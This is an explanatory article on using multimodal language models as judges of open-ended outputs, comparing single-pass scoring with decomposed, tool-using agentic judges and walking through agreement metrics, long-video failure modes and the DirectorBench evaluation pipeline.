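# Multimodal language models as agentic judges: decomposed checking and single-pass scoring of open-ended outputs

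## What is a judge model, and in what ways can its work be divided?

A judge model is a language model that grades or compares the outputs of other models. Developers use its verdicts to rank systems, to choose training data, and as rewards in reinforcement learning, which trains a model to produce outputs that score well. A multimodal language model accepts images, video or sound as well as text, so it can judge a picture or a film. The simplest kind of judge, a single-pass judge, receives the whole output once and returns its verdict in one call, without gathering further evidence. The work can also be divided, in at least five different ways.

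### Why open-ended outputs need a judge

A few lines of code can grade a multiple-choice test against its answer key, but there is no such key for a request like "make a three-minute film about a girl who loses her red coat." Thousands of quite different films would satisfy the request, and a key containing one of them would fail all the others. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes the same difficulty with chatbots. Most of its test questions had no reference answer, which made it extremely hard to write a rule-based grading program.

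People can grade such work, and their judgement is still the standard that researchers test all other methods against. But human grading is slow and expensive, and graders disagree. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) points out that these problems are most serious when grading must run continuously during training or across a large public leaderboard.

Older automatic metrics take little compute, but they measure quality poorly. BLEU and ROUGE count the words and short phrases that a text shares with a human-written reference, so a good summary that uses different words scores badly, while one that copies the reference but drops the word "not" scores well. BERTScore reduces this problem by comparing embeddings, the lists of numbers a neural network uses to represent meaning, but it still needs a reference. *G-EVAL* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023) compared such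 metrics with human ratings of news summaries. On a correlation scale where 1 means the same ordering as the humans and 0 means no relation, the ROUGE-L variant reached 0.165 and BERTScore 0.225.

Embedding scores for images do no better. CLIP-Score measures how closely the embeddings of the prompt and the picture point in the same direction. *VIEScore* (Ku, Jiang et al., 2023) found that on text-to-image generation, CLIP-Score correlated at −0.09 with people's overall ratings, while the human raters correlated at 0.47 with each other. Part of the trouble is that the average CLIP-Score of any decent system is between 0.25 and 0.35, which leaves little room to tell systems apart. CLIP-Score also cannot detect when an editing model has changed more of the picture than the user asked for, and LPIPS, which measures the visual distance between two images, misses wrong shadows and lighting. All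 these metrics return only a number, whereas a language model can read the task and explain why it gave an output a low score.

### Scores, comparisons and rubrics

A pointwise judge scores one output on a scale. A pairwise judge sees two outputs for the same task and picks the better one, usually with the option of a tie. Either can also receive a reference solution, which Zheng and colleagues used for maths questions.

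Comparing every pair among n systems takes n(n − 1)/2 judgements per task, so ten systems need 45 and a hundred need 4,950, whereas pointwise judging needs one per system. However, a pointwise judge may miss a small difference between two good outputs, and its absolute scores may shift when a developer changes the judge model. Liu and colleagues also noticed that pointwise judges return whole numbers even when the prompt asks for decimals, and that one number, such as 3 on a scale of 1 to 5, tends to dominate. To correct for this, they weight each possible score by its probability: score = Σ p(s) × s. If the judge would answer 3 with probability 0.6 and 4 with 0.4, the output gets 3.4. GPT-4 did not provide those probabilities at the time, so they estimated them by asking it twenty times.

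A pairwise win does not establish that the winner is noticeably better. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two small OpenAI models scored paired responses on a ten-point scale, and the average gap between the two responses was 0.19 points for one model and 0.36 for the other, neither statistically significant. When comparing the responses directly, the same models still picked winners, and on many questions with almost no score gap the winner changed from one run to the next. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) added distractor features to responses, which flipped pairwise preferences in about 35% of cases and absolute scores in 9%.

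In both formats, a rubric defines what counts as good. It lists the criteria for a task, often with a description of each score level. The term comes from education, as do the three levels of detail that Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) describe in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*. A holistic rubric asks for one overall judgement of the film. An analytic rubric asks for separate scores, say for story and for sound. An atomic rubric reduces each criterion to a yes-or-no question, such as whether the coat stays red in every shot. They also want criteria to be independent, which is hard to achieve. For example, "the film is visually consistent" and "the coat stays red" overlap, so if the coat turns blue, the film loses marks under both.

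Two papers that both report "rubric-based judging" may have tested quite different procedures. *RubriX* (2026) describes the convention of the evaluation toolkit Ragas, where a rubric describes each score level, typically from 1 to 5, and the judge returns the level that fits best. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), rubric-based evaluation means a binary verdict on each criterion, with no numeric scale.

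In June 2023 Zheng and colleagues released MT-Bench, a set of eighty two-turn questions on subjects from writing to maths, and compared GPT-4's verdicts with about 3,000 votes, mostly from graduate students. G-Eval, from the same year, gave GPT-4 one criterion per prompt, along with evaluation steps the model had written itself, and reached a correlation of 0.514 on news summaries, compared with 0.165 for ROUGE-L. That December, VIEScore applied the idea to generated images. Two months later Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *MLLM-as-a-Judge*, tested eleven models on pointwise scoring, pairwise comparison and batch ranking, using material from 14 datasets. GPT-4V did best, with a correlation of 0.490 on scores and an accuracy of 0.773 on pairs without ties (0.636 with ties). Newer models have since replaced all of these judges, so the figures don't reflect current performance. *When Vision-Language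 Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) lists several successor benchmarks, including Judge Anything, which adds video and audio. Experiments in *Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation* (2026) still found systematic weaknesses in multimodal judges.

### Five ways to divide the work

You and colleagues write the ordinary case as a function:

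verdict = J(output, context)

Here J is the judge model, and the context is everything else the developer puts in the prompt: the task, the rubric, and perhaps a reference answer or graded examples. This is called the fixed-context setting. The judge may reason at length, but its only evidence is the output, the context and what it learned in training. If the verdict depends on whether a program runs, or on a fact the judge never learned, the judge has to guess.

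Suppose a developer wants to judge the film about the red coat, which has twenty shots and a spoken narration. The developer has five separate things to change.

The developer can split the criteria, asking the judge about story, sound and continuity instead of overall quality. Ku and colleagues did this for images. When a picture had to combine two given objects, their judge gave two groups of scores, each on a scale of 0 to 10. The first group covered how well the picture followed the prompt and how closely each object resembled its original, and the second covered naturalness and freedom from distortion. Splitting the criteria requires an aggregation rule, a formula that combines the scores into one. Theirs multiplies the lowest scores from the two groups and takes the square root. Scores of 9, 8 and 3 in the first group and 8 and 7 in the second give √(3 × 7), or about 4.6. Using each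 group's average instead of its lowest score would give about 7.1. The aggregation rule can therefore produce much of what looks like the effect of splitting the criteria.

The developer can also split the output, dividing a film into shots or scenes, or a written answer into claims. Splitting the output this way does not require extra calls. In *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, Zhang (2026) had a judge list the claims in an answer, check each against a reference and return a verdict, all within one response.

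How many calls to use is a separate decision. Twelve yes-or-no questions about the film can go into one batched call or into twelve calls with one question each. The questions and the evidence stay the same, but the choice affects how much else is in the prompt while the judge answers and how much the developer pays. Extra calls can also repeat a question to steady an estimate, without dividing the work, as when Liu and colleagues drew twenty samples for each score.

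Adding tools gives the judge model information from outside itself, called an external signal. A shot detector, for example, returns the times of the cuts, and a speech recogniser returns a transcript of the narration. Of the five changes, only this one can supply a fact the judge could not have extracted from the film by itself, although tools can also return wrong information.

Last, the developer can make the next check depend on earlier findings. A judge that notices a blue coat in shot nine might request more frames from shots eight to ten before it rules. You et al. distinguish this from following a procedure prescribed in advance, and from following a plan that the judge makes from the initial input. A system can use tools without adapting in this way, as when a script always runs the shot detector and then the speech recogniser.

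An agentic judge runs checks and uses their results before giving a verdict, so it can draw on evidence beyond the original output and context. You et al. exclude systems that take a vote over ten independent overall scores, or that have five personas, such as a "critic" and a "scientist", each score the same film. They include a fixed web search if the judge uses what it returns, and a fixed round of critique if a later assessment uses an earlier one, even without tools. A reader can therefore infer little from the label "agentic" about which of the five changes a system makes.

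These distinctions matter because papers tend to make several changes to a judge at once. In the January 2026 version of their survey, You and colleagues presented the move from plain to agentic judges as a single shift that included collaborating agents, verification with tools and finer-grained assessment. In the later version, they are more cautious and note that the common benchmarks for reward models do not isolate what planning, tools, aggregation or stopping rules each contribute.

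A study might compare a single-pass judge with a system that cuts the film into shots, asks one question per call and runs a shot detector, and find that correlation with human ratings rises from 0.40 to 0.50. The detector alone could explain the gain, as could the narrower questions or simply the larger amount of text that the model produced before answering. The shot-by-shot split may even have lowered the correlation, with the other changes masking the loss. Five on-off choices allow up to 32 combinations, and this study tests only two. A buyer could use the result to choose between the two systems, but not to determine which change helped.

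The solution is to change one thing at a time, and Zhang's experiment is a useful example. It compares four ways of judging whether a reference supports an answer, each in a single call, with the same judge model, the same inputs in the same layout and instructions of similar detail. The main difference is whether the judge breaks the answer, the reference, both or neither into claims. Zhang acknowledges that the control is imperfect. The amount of text the judge writes varies between designs, and the prompt for splitting neither text mentions completeness, while the main prompt for splitting the answer does not. Zhang ran a second version of the answer-splitting prompt partly to check the effect of that difference.

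### How to measure whether a judge agrees with people

Whether any of these changes helps depends on the yardstick, and a handful of measures recur.

Pearson correlation measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. Suppose people score five films 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and a judge scores them 2, 3, 4, 5 and 10. For each film, the human score's difference from the human average is multiplied by the judge score's difference from the judge's average. These products add up to 18. Dividing 18 by the square root of the product of the two sums of squared differences, √(10 × 38.8), gives 0.91. Spearman correlation applies the same formula to ranks, and here it is exactly 1 because the judge put the films in the same order as people did. If the judge swaps its scores for the top two films, Spearman falls to 0.9 and Pearson falls further, to 0.66, because the judge's unusually high 10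 now goes to the film people scored 4.

Adding two points to every score leaves both correlations unchanged, so neither measure can detect a judge that is uniformly generous. This is harmless for a ranking but serious for a pass mark. Scores that hardly vary, however, can lower the correlation. In the 2024 image benchmark, Chen and colleagues found that Gemini gave most responses about 4 out of 5 and seldom a 1 or 2, which they said explained much of its low correlation of 0.304.

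Yes-or-no verdicts need something else. Plain accuracy misleads when one answer is rare, and faults often are: nineteen of the film's twenty shots may be fine. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, give a case with 1,000 responses, of which 83 break a safety rule. Judge A catches 63 of the 83 and correctly clears 784 of the 917 harmless ones. Judge B catches only 47 but clears 848. On plain accuracy B wins, by 90% to 85%. Balanced accuracy takes the success rate on each class separately and averages the two:

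- Judge A: (63/83 + 784/917) / 2 = 0.81
- Judge B: (47/83 + 848/917) / 2 = 0.75

A judge that cleared every response would score 92% on plain accuracy but 0.5 on balanced accuracy, the same as a coin flip. Collot and colleagues also prefer balanced accuracy because judges understate the difference in how often two models break the rule. On average, a judge reports the true difference multiplied by the gap between its catch rate and its false-alarm rate. If the models really differ by 10 percentage points, Judge A will report about 6.1 on average and Judge B about 4.9. Plain accuracy is good enough for pairwise judging, since neither position is rare.

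These scales are not directly comparable, because random guessing earns 0 on the scoring measure and 0.5 on the pairwise one. Measured from chance to perfect, GPT-4V's 0.490 on scores is just under halfway, and its 0.773 on pairs is a little over halfway. Chen and colleagues concluded that multimodal judges were better at comparing than at scoring, but those two averages alone would be weak support for that conclusion.

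Each of these numbers also needs a ceiling for comparison, usually the level of human agreement, which Zheng and colleagues define as the chance that two randomly chosen raters give the same verdict on a randomly chosen question. Suppose three people compare two pairs of films. They are unanimous on the first pair but split two to one on the second, where only one of the three possible pairings of raters agrees. Human agreement is the average of 1 and 1/3, or 67%. A judge that sides with the majority both times agrees with all three people on the first pair and two of the three on the second, which averages to 83%. A judge can therefore appear to agree with people better than they agree with each other, as GPT-4 did on MT-Bench, with 85% against 81% when ties were excluded. GPT-4 matched the majority view well, which is a more modest achievement than grading better than a person.

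Some of that agreement is due to chance. If two raters each pass 90% of clips at random, they will agree on 82% of them (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa corrects for this, so raters who actually agree on 90% of those clips get a score of (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. Krippendorff's alpha makes a similar correction for any number of raters. Collot and colleagues warn that such corrections can push the score towards zero when one class is rare, even for a judge that handles the rare class well.

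Agreement between people limits how closely a judge can be expected to match them, and that agreement can be low. Across its seven image tasks, VIEScore with GPT-4o correlated at about 0.40 with people, while people correlated at 0.45 with each other. These figures are for individual outputs and don't measure agreement on the ranking of whole systems. Liu and colleagues cite a study in which people compared summaries by professional writers with summaries by GPT-3.5, and Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.07. When human agreement is that close to chance, a judge's low agreement with human verdicts is very little evidence of the judge's quality.

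## Why does a single pass struggle with long outputs made of many segments?

Suppose the film about the red coat lasts three minutes and its twenty shots average nine seconds each. Multimodal models usually process video as a series of still frames. A single-pass judge that receives 32 evenly spaced frames gets one every 180/32 ≈ 5.6 seconds. If a character has six fingers for half a second, the chance that a frame shows the error is 0.5/5.6, or about 9%. A three-second shot has only a 53% chance of appearing in any frame, so the judge may not see some of the shorter shots at all.

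The number of pairs of shots that could be inconsistent also grows quickly. Twenty shots have 19 transitions, but a character could change between any of 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 pairs. Forty shots have 39 transitions and 780 pairs. Some checks don't need every pair. To check the coat across twenty shots, a judge can compare each later shot with the first, which takes 19 comparisons. Comparing only neighbouring shots also takes 19, but it can miss a coat that gradually changes from red to orange. If a kitchen appears in shot four and not again until shot fifteen, the judge has to compare those two shots to notice that the window has moved.

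A single pass struggles with long outputs for four main reasons. Sampling or compression may remove the evidence of a fault. The evidence may reach the judge but be scattered among unrelated frames. The fault may lie in the relation between shots, so no single shot shows it. Finally, the judge may detect the fault but lose it when combining many qualities into one score.

### Lost evidence

*Moment-Video* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measures how well models notice brief events. Its 1,000 questions test video understanding rather than grading, but a judge cannot grade an event it misses. In a sample of 300 questions, 88% of the events lasted a second or less. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 26.9% of the questions correctly at one frame per second and 38.3% at five, so the lower rate had missed evidence that the model could use. Accuracy did not improve further at eight or sixteen frames per second.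 The best model, Seed-2.0-Pro, scored 39.6%, while people scored 84.3% on a sample of the questions.

Missing frames explain only some of these errors. Two annotators checked 300 of the questions to see whether the frames sampled at eight per second contained enough information to answer each one. For each model in this check, they judged the frames sufficient on at least 278 questions, but the models answered only 21% to 32% of those correctly.

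*SLVMEval* (Matsuda, Kudo and colleagues, 2026) tested judges directly by damaging some of the clips in videos made by people and asking the judges to pick the better version. The videos averaged 19 minutes and ran up to almost three hours. The full videos did not fit into GPT-5's context, the maximum input it can process at once, so the researchers gave it only the centre frame of each clip. One type of damage replaced moving clips with a still copy of their centre frame, so the frames GPT-5 saw looked much the same in both versions. People chose the moving version 95.9% of the time and GPT-5 only 35.3%. Guessing would give 50%, so something else in the frames must have led GPT-5 to prefer the frozen version.

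Compression can lose evidence too. Some systems turn a long video into a short summary or a compact numerical form before any reasoning starts. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Long Video Agent* that this step is often irreversible. If the summary omits the blue coat in shot nine, later reasoning cannot recover it.

Sampling may matter less than this suggests. *KeyFrame-Compass* (2026) reports that a judge's scores for generated videos varied only slightly between eight, four and two frames per second. But two frames per second is about eleven times as dense as 32 frames over three minutes. Stable scores can also be inaccurate, because a judge can miss the same fault at every frame rate.

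### Scattered evidence

A judge may also have to find a few relevant moments in mostly irrelevant material. *PlaylistEval* (Islam and Song, 2026) tested this by having judges compare two written answers to a question about 100 hours of related videos, where the evidence lay in two distant segments. Every judge received 128 frames, however long the collection was. Spread evenly over 100 hours, that is one frame every 47 minutes.

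Gemma 4 26B chose the right answer 62.9% of the time when given only the two relevant segments, about an hour in total. Its accuracy fell to 49.2%, about the same as a coin flip, when it was given frames spread evenly over the full 100-hour collection. A search system that picked frames by their similarity to the question reduced that loss from 13.7 points to 3.2. Gemini 3.7 Flash with the search system was the best judge on the full collection, at 75.4%. Human raters agreed with the intended answer on 93.0% of a sample.

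Islam and Song then examined 100 wrong verdicts from the four strongest judges. In 61% of cases, the search system never found the evidence. In another 15%, it found the right half-minute of video, but the sampled frames missed the decisive moment. So about three quarters of the errors came from losing evidence in the search that the judges had to rely on. In 16%, the evidence reached the judge, but other retrieved material misled it. The judge simply misread a frame in only 6%.

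A three-minute film is a much easier case, so these figures give little indication of the size of the effect there. Performance also tends to fall with length among shorter videos, but the evidence is weaker. In the *Moment-Video* tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy fell from 40.8% on clips of five to ten seconds to 29.0% on clips of twenty to sixty seconds. It was 4.8% on videos over three minutes, but the tests included few of those. Matsuda and colleagues found that most judges tended to do worse on longer videos for nine of their ten types of damage, but the trend was not statistically significant.

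### Relations between segments

Some faults exist only in the way shots fit together. The *SLVMEval* results are useful here because the same judge, GPT-5, faced both kinds of fault under the same sampling:

| Damage to the video | GPT-5 correct | People correct |
|---|---|---|
| New backgrounds in some clips | 98.9% | 95.0% |
| Lower contrast in some clips | 90.1% | 96.5% |
| Five clips removed | 51.3% | 84.7% |
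| Five clips moved elsewhere | 50.3% | 86.6% |

GPT-5 matched or nearly matched people when the damage was visible within individual frames, but performed at chance when the damage affected which events were present and in what order. Sampling cannot fully explain this, since moving a clip does not remove its centre frame from the input. The length of the text may also have hurt GPT-5's performance, because it had to check the order against a written prompt that averaged about 58,000 characters. GPT-5's successors may do better.

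Liu, Zhu and colleagues also tested whether models use frame order by shuffling the frames before asking questions. Shuffling did not lower any of the three tested models' accuracy on questions about whether something happened. On counting repeated events, it cut Qwen3.6-27B's accuracy from 21.4% to 11.0%. A judge can therefore confirm that the coat appears without knowing the order of the frames, but it needs the order to tell whether the girl lost the coat before or after she reached the station.

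In *MSAVBench*, Wei, Han and colleagues (2026) evaluate generated films of up to 15 shots and measure consistency across shots separately from quality within each shot. They argue that direct scoring by a vision-language model is unreliable for qualities such as narrative coherence, because the scores depend on the wording of the prompt and the model may report things that are not in the film. They also found such models unreliable at predicting where shots begin and end. A judge that puts a cut in the wrong place may treat an intended change of scene as a continuity error.

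### Many qualities in one number

Suppose nineteen of the film's twenty shots deserve 5 out of 5 and one ruined shot deserves 1. The average is (19 × 5 + 1)/20 = 4.8. A judge that returns whole numbers, as the G-Eval experiments found judges tend to do, would give the film a 5, so the score would not reflect the ruined shot even though the judge detected it.

A single score also doesn't show where the problem is. A film with a good story and poor sound can get the same 3 as one with a poor story and good sound. *MSBench* (2026) raises a similar objection to metrics that score the whole video, such as CLIP similarity. They don't link a failure to a particular shot or transition, so a developer can't use them to check whether the film followed its shot plan.

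It is harder to show that merging makes a judge less accurate. *FVScore* (Do, Le et al., 2026) describes a generated warehouse video in which a mechanical arm misses a box and the box changes size. A plain judge gave the video a perfect 1.00 for physical plausibility, while people gave it 0.35. The score alone doesn't show whether the judge failed to detect the faults or detected them and gave them too little weight.

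### Do multi-event prompts make the judge worse?

FVScore, a system by Do and colleagues, breaks a prompt into small claims and checks them separately. They compared it with several other judges, including Gemini 3 Flash with self-consistency, which asks the model the same question several times and combines the answers. Each answer still comes from a single pass over the video.

The single-event prompts came from three public test sets, EvalCrafter, VideoFeedback2 and VideoFeedback. The multi-event prompts came from FVBench, which was built for this evaluation. Each of its 200 prompts includes an explicit time constraint, at least three connected requirements, a condition that may or may not arise, and a requirement involving sound. The table gives the Pearson correlation with human ratings of how well the video matches its prompt. The FVScore figures leave out its final calibration step,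 which uses examples from videos that people had already rated.

| Test set | Prompts | Self-consistency judge | FVScore, uncalibrated | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvalCrafter | single-event | 0.691 | 0.693 | 0.002 |
| VideoFeedback2 | single-event | 0.615 | 0.697 | 0.082 |
| VideoFeedback | single-event | 0.428 | 0.558 | 0.130 |
| FVBench | multi-event | 0.360 | 0.550 | 0.190 |

Do and colleagues conclude that holistic judges get notably worse on multi-event prompts, but complexity may not be the main reason for the drop. The judge's correlation on the multi-event set, FVBench, is 0.331 lower than on EvalCrafter, a fall of almost half. However, it is only 0.068 lower than on VideoFeedback, a single-event set where the judge scores 0.428. The apparent effect of multi-event prompts therefore varies almost fivefold depending on which simple set is used for comparison.

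The FVBench videos also come from newer generators, Veo 3.1 and Seedance 2.0, than those in the public sets, which date from 2024 and 2025. The rating process differed too. On FVBench, two annotators had to agree on every score before recording it, and a third then reviewed it. This may produce careful ratings, but it leaves no independent scores for measuring how closely humans agree, so it is unclear how far 0.360 is below the best result a judge could reach.

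FVScore also does worse on FVBench than on EvalCrafter. Its correlation falls by 0.143 without calibration, a little over 40% of the judge's fall, and from 0.734 to 0.579 with calibration. FVBench is harder for both methods, whether because of its events, its videos or its ratings.

VideoScore2, another holistic judge, learned from human ratings and reaches 0.582 on VideoFeedback, slightly better than the calibrated FVScore at 0.564. Holistic scoring can therefore work reasonably well on that set, and the 0.428 must partly reflect the particular judge. VideoScore2 drops to 0.349 on FVBench. The drop is consistent with the complexity explanation, but VideoScore2 may simply be better suited to VideoFeedback's videos and rating style, since some of its developers also built that set.

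The best evidence that complexity causes the difficulty is the kind of mistake the judges made. Do and colleagues found that holistic judges struggled with exceptions, deadlines and rules that apply to every repetition of an event. For example, when a guard had to tap a badge to enter a corridor, holistic judges often recognised that the guard went in but could miss that the door had started to open before the tap. We would expect this kind of error if relations between events are the problem. A proper test would add events to the same prompts one at a time, keeping the generator and raters the same.

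For short, single-event clips, a single pass does nearly as well as decomposed checking. On EvalCrafter, the two methods are nearly tied on matching the prompt, and the self-consistency judge scores slightly higher than uncalibrated FVScore on consistency over time (0.571 against 0.557). This may be because 32 frames sample a five-second clip every 0.16 seconds, so a half-second fault appears in at least three of them. A single-shot clip also has no transitions and no pairs of shots to compare. Of the four causes, only the merging of qualities still fully applies.

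### Do longer contexts and native video input help?

A longer context allows more frames, so less evidence is lost. At two frames per second, the three-minute film becomes 360 frames, and any half-second fault appears in at least one. Submitting the video file itself, known as native video input, does not guarantee this, because the model or its provider still samples the file. At one frame per second, a half-second fault has a 50% chance of being missed.

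A good score on long videos does not prove that a model used the pictures. Liu, Liu and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly answered 78.9% of questions about hour-long television episodes when given the full video and subtitles, while Grok correctly answered 76.9% with the subtitles alone. The comparison is rough because the models differ, but the dialogue was enough to answer many of the questions.

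*AgentVidBench* (An, Jang and colleagues, 2026) compared a single pass with an agent that could choose which part of a video to inspect and at what frame rate, using 100 questions on videos with a median length of about five and a half minutes. GPT-5's score rose from 29% on 50 fixed frames to 49% as an agent, and Claude Opus 4.7's rose from 30% to 54%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose single pass already used one frame per second, rose only from 51% to 58%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did not improve. The agent always used Gemini 2.5 Pro to inspect the video, whichever model did the planning, so these results do not establish that denser input removes most of the benefit of a second look. GPT-5 may have gained mainly from access to a model that is better at inspecting video, since its 49% as an agent is still below the 51% that Gemini 2.5 Pro scored in a single pass.

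Longer inputs do not solve the problem of scattered evidence, and may make it worse by adding irrelevant material. Islam and Song found that playing the audio at double speed, which shortened the input by more than a quarter, slightly improved accuracy. Selecting only the relevant parts of the input can also fail. Islam and Song's best search system placed both relevant segments in its top ten for only 37.9% of questions. Yan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) warn in *Symphony* that searching by similarity can lose key information when a question is complex. In the *Moment-Video* tests, one selection method captured 567 of 609 brief events, while evenly spaced frames captured 582.

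More frames give a judge the information it needs to compare shots, but it still has to compare them. GPT-5 was at chance on the order of events even though its input included the moved clips. More context also doesn't stop a judge from merging separate qualities, because that happens when it writes its verdict. Asking for a separate score for each quality and a list of faults with their times would help with that, and the judge could return both in a single pass.

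## How is a judge split into agents that use tools?

An agentic judge works in a loop. It chooses a check, runs it, adds the result to its notes and repeats, then reads its verdict from the notes. You and colleagues write this as four functions:

- action: aₜ ~ π(· | sₜ)
- observation: oₜ = Ω(aₜ)
- update: sₜ₊₁ = u(sₜ, aₜ, oₜ)
- verdict: ŷ = g(s_T)

At step t, the judge's state sₜ contains the output, the context and the results of earlier checks. The policy π chooses an action from the state, such as running a tool or asking another model a narrow question, and the symbol ~ means the choice can be partly random. Ω carries out the action and returns an observation, which the update u adds to the state. After the last step, T, the function g turns the final state into a verdict.

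For the film about the red coat, the first state contains the film and the request. The judge runs a shot detector, which returns 19 cuts, so the next state also lists 20 shots. The judge then queries a vision model for the colour of the coat in each shot, and the model returns blue for shot nine and red for the rest. Before giving a verdict, the judge extracts more frames from shot nine to check whether the lighting made the coat look blue. A single-pass judge takes no actions, so its verdict is g(s₀).

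Because g takes only the last state as input, a finding affects the verdict only if the update keeps it. You et al. describe judges that assess long computer sessions and summarise older steps once their notes grow too long. The summary may omit a fault that the judge has already found.

### Who decides what to check next

In what You and colleagues call prescribed execution, a developer fixes the whole sequence of checks in advance. In input-conditioned planning, the judge writes a plan to suit the film and the request, so a silent film would get no questions about narration, and then carries out the plan unchanged. In observation-driven revision, the results of one check can change the next, as when the blue coat led to a request for more frames.

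A fixed rule such as "if one shot differs in colour, extract ten more frames from it" is enough for revision, because a finding triggers a further check even if no language model makes the decision. One system can combine the three, for instance by running fixed stages but choosing the questions within each stage to suit the film.

Fixed checks take a predictable amount of compute and are the same for every film. Adaptive checks let the judge examine doubtful parts more closely, but they make scores harder to compare. If one film gets twelve checks and another gets thirty, the second may score lower only because the judge inspected it more closely.

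Most agentic judges so far have used tools suited to text and code. In a sample of 34 judges that use tools, You et al. counted 60 uses of different kinds of tool. Code execution accounted for 17 and web search for 13, compared with seven for vision models and three for image operations such as cropping. None of their nine categories is for audio tools.

### Why role names and repeated votes are not enough

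An agent in these systems is usually a language model with its own instructions, share of the evidence and sometimes tools. You et al. catalogued 102 such components from 24 papers. An agent's role name is a poor guide to what it does. In ChatEval, a debate system for judging text, the "critic" is only a model prompted to take a certain point of view. In MATH-VF, which checks mathematical reasoning, the critic examines formal statements that an earlier step produced. In Table-Critic, which corrects reasoning about tables, the critic can use tools.

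Under one test, a system is an agentic judge if it has a specific thing to check, an operation that checks it, a result, and a later step that uses the result. Repeated overall scores fail this test because no call checks anything in particular or uses what another call found. For example, if the frames sampled from a video skip a character's blue coat, every score will miss it. Three agents that separately check the coat, the dialogue and the cuts can pass the test, even if a simple formula combines their results and none of them has a role name.

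Passing the test doesn't make a judge more accurate, and the survey's own comparison on shared benchmarks found no uniform advantage for agentic judges.

### A full example: DirectorBench

*DirectorBench* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) judges long generated videos in fixed stages but chooses its checks to suit each video. Every test case starts from a written specification with a target length, a three-act story, descriptions of the shots, and requirements for camera, lighting and sound. One specification asks for a 65-second romance in which a girl chases a boy through the rain. A language model turns the specification into a request, a video system makes the video, and the judge checks it against the facts listed in the specification, without a reference video.

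**Preprocessing.** Ordinary software extracts measurements before any agent gives a score. PySceneDetect finds the cuts, and other tools pick representative frames, measure how much colour and motion change at each cut, separate the audio and transcribe the speech. A simple lip-sync tool checks whether movement around the mouth rises and falls with the audio's loudness. If a tool fails, the pipeline logs the failure, includes it in the agents' prompts and continues.

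**Content profile.** A vision-language model looks at the representative frames and helps fill in a profile of 18 attributes, such as whether the film has characters, dialogue or fast motion. The profile determines which of DirectorBench's 40 criteria, or "checkpoints", apply to the film. Eight criteria cover the script, eleven the picture, seven the sound, nine the match between text, picture and sound, and five technical stability. The lip-sync check, for example, applies only if the profile records both speaking characters and dialogue, so a landscape film without people doesn't lose marks for lip-sync.

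**Specialist agents.** Four agents then work in parallel on the script, the picture, the sound and stability. Each rates its own checkpoints from 1 to 5, using a description of each level. All the agents run on the same model, GPT-5.4 by default. The split gives each agent a narrower task, but their ratings aren't independent because a weakness in the shared model could affect all of them.

**Cross-modal agent.** After the specialists finish, a fifth agent checks whether the picture matches the specification and the sound. It may use the specialists' findings as leads, but it has to verify them against the specification and the tool results. For example, if the sound agent reports footsteps at some moment, the cross-modal agent can check whether anyone is walking then.

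**Synthesis.** The last stage rescales the ratings to run from 0 to 1 and combines them into a score for each dimension, such as picture or sound:

S = Σ(s × c) / Σc

Here s is the score on a checkpoint and c is the confidence in that score. The system bases its confidence on whether the tools worked and whether their outputs and the agents' reasoning agree, not on the model's own statement of how sure it is. Suppose three picture checks apply to the film about the red coat, and rescaling turns a rating of 1 into 0 and a rating of 5 into 1. These numbers are invented.

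| Check | Rating | Score s | Confidence c | s × c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face stays the same | 5 | 1.00 | 0.9 | 0.900 |
| Clothing stays the same | 2 | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.225 |
| Light comes from a consistent direction | 4 | 0.75 | 0.6 | 0.450 |
| Total | | | 2.4 | 1.575 |

The picture score is 1.575 / 2.4 = 0.66. If the tools give conflicting results about the coat and confidence in the clothing check falls from 0.9 to 0.3, the score rises to 1.425 / 1.8 = 0.79. The film and all three ratings are the same, but the lower confidence gives the fault less weight. This is reasonable if the fault may be a false alarm. If the fault is real but hard to measure, the film scores higher only because the fault is difficult to confirm. The final report does flag low-confidence results for a person to review.

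The overall score is then a weighted average of the dimensions, with weights that depend on which of seven user profiles is chosen. Suppose the film scores 0.9 on script, 0.66 on picture, 0.7 on sound and 0.5 on the match between them. The "Story-First" profile puts 55% of the weight on the script and 15% on each of the others, which gives 0.77. The "Visual-Heavy" profile, with weights of 15%, 50%, 10% and 25%, gives 0.66. Each profile also has strict requirements, such as perfect lip-sync, and Chen and colleagues write that breaking one brings a significant penalty. But their formula for the overall score has no term for this penalty, so it is unclear how the system applies it.

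In the survey's terms, DirectorBench combines prescribed execution with input-conditioned planning. Its stages form a graph without loops, so the film cannot go back to preprocessing for a new set of cuts if the picture agent returns a surprising result.

### What DirectorBench found

Chen and colleagues used the judge to compare four systems that make long videos. Transition quality scored lowest of the reported measures, averaging 0.256, and even the best system, Kling's Canvas Agent, reached only 0.356. Coherence over time averaged 0.405, and the match between picture and sound averaged 0.416. User demand fulfilment, or how well a film meets the request, averaged 0.71. Chen and colleagues conclude that current systems can usually produce what the user asked for within a shot but struggle to connect the shots.

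The conclusion is plausible, but a comparison between different measures is weak evidence for it. If the rescaling is linear, 0.256 corresponds to an average rating of about 2.0 out of 5, and 0.71 to about 3.8. Whether a transition is rated 2 or 3 depends on how strictly the rubric defines those levels. Rating professionally edited films would show how high good transitions score on this scale. It is also unclear which checks produced the two figures, because neither transition quality nor user demand fulfilment is named among the paper's 40 listed checkpoints.

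In a human study, fourteen annotators rated the videos on 16 criteria. Like the judge, they found continuity between shots among the weakest aspects and were more favourable about how well the films followed the request. This suggests that the judge identifies the right general weaknesses. But the main text gives no correlation or agreement rate, so the study doesn't establish how accurately the judge scores an individual film or checkpoint.

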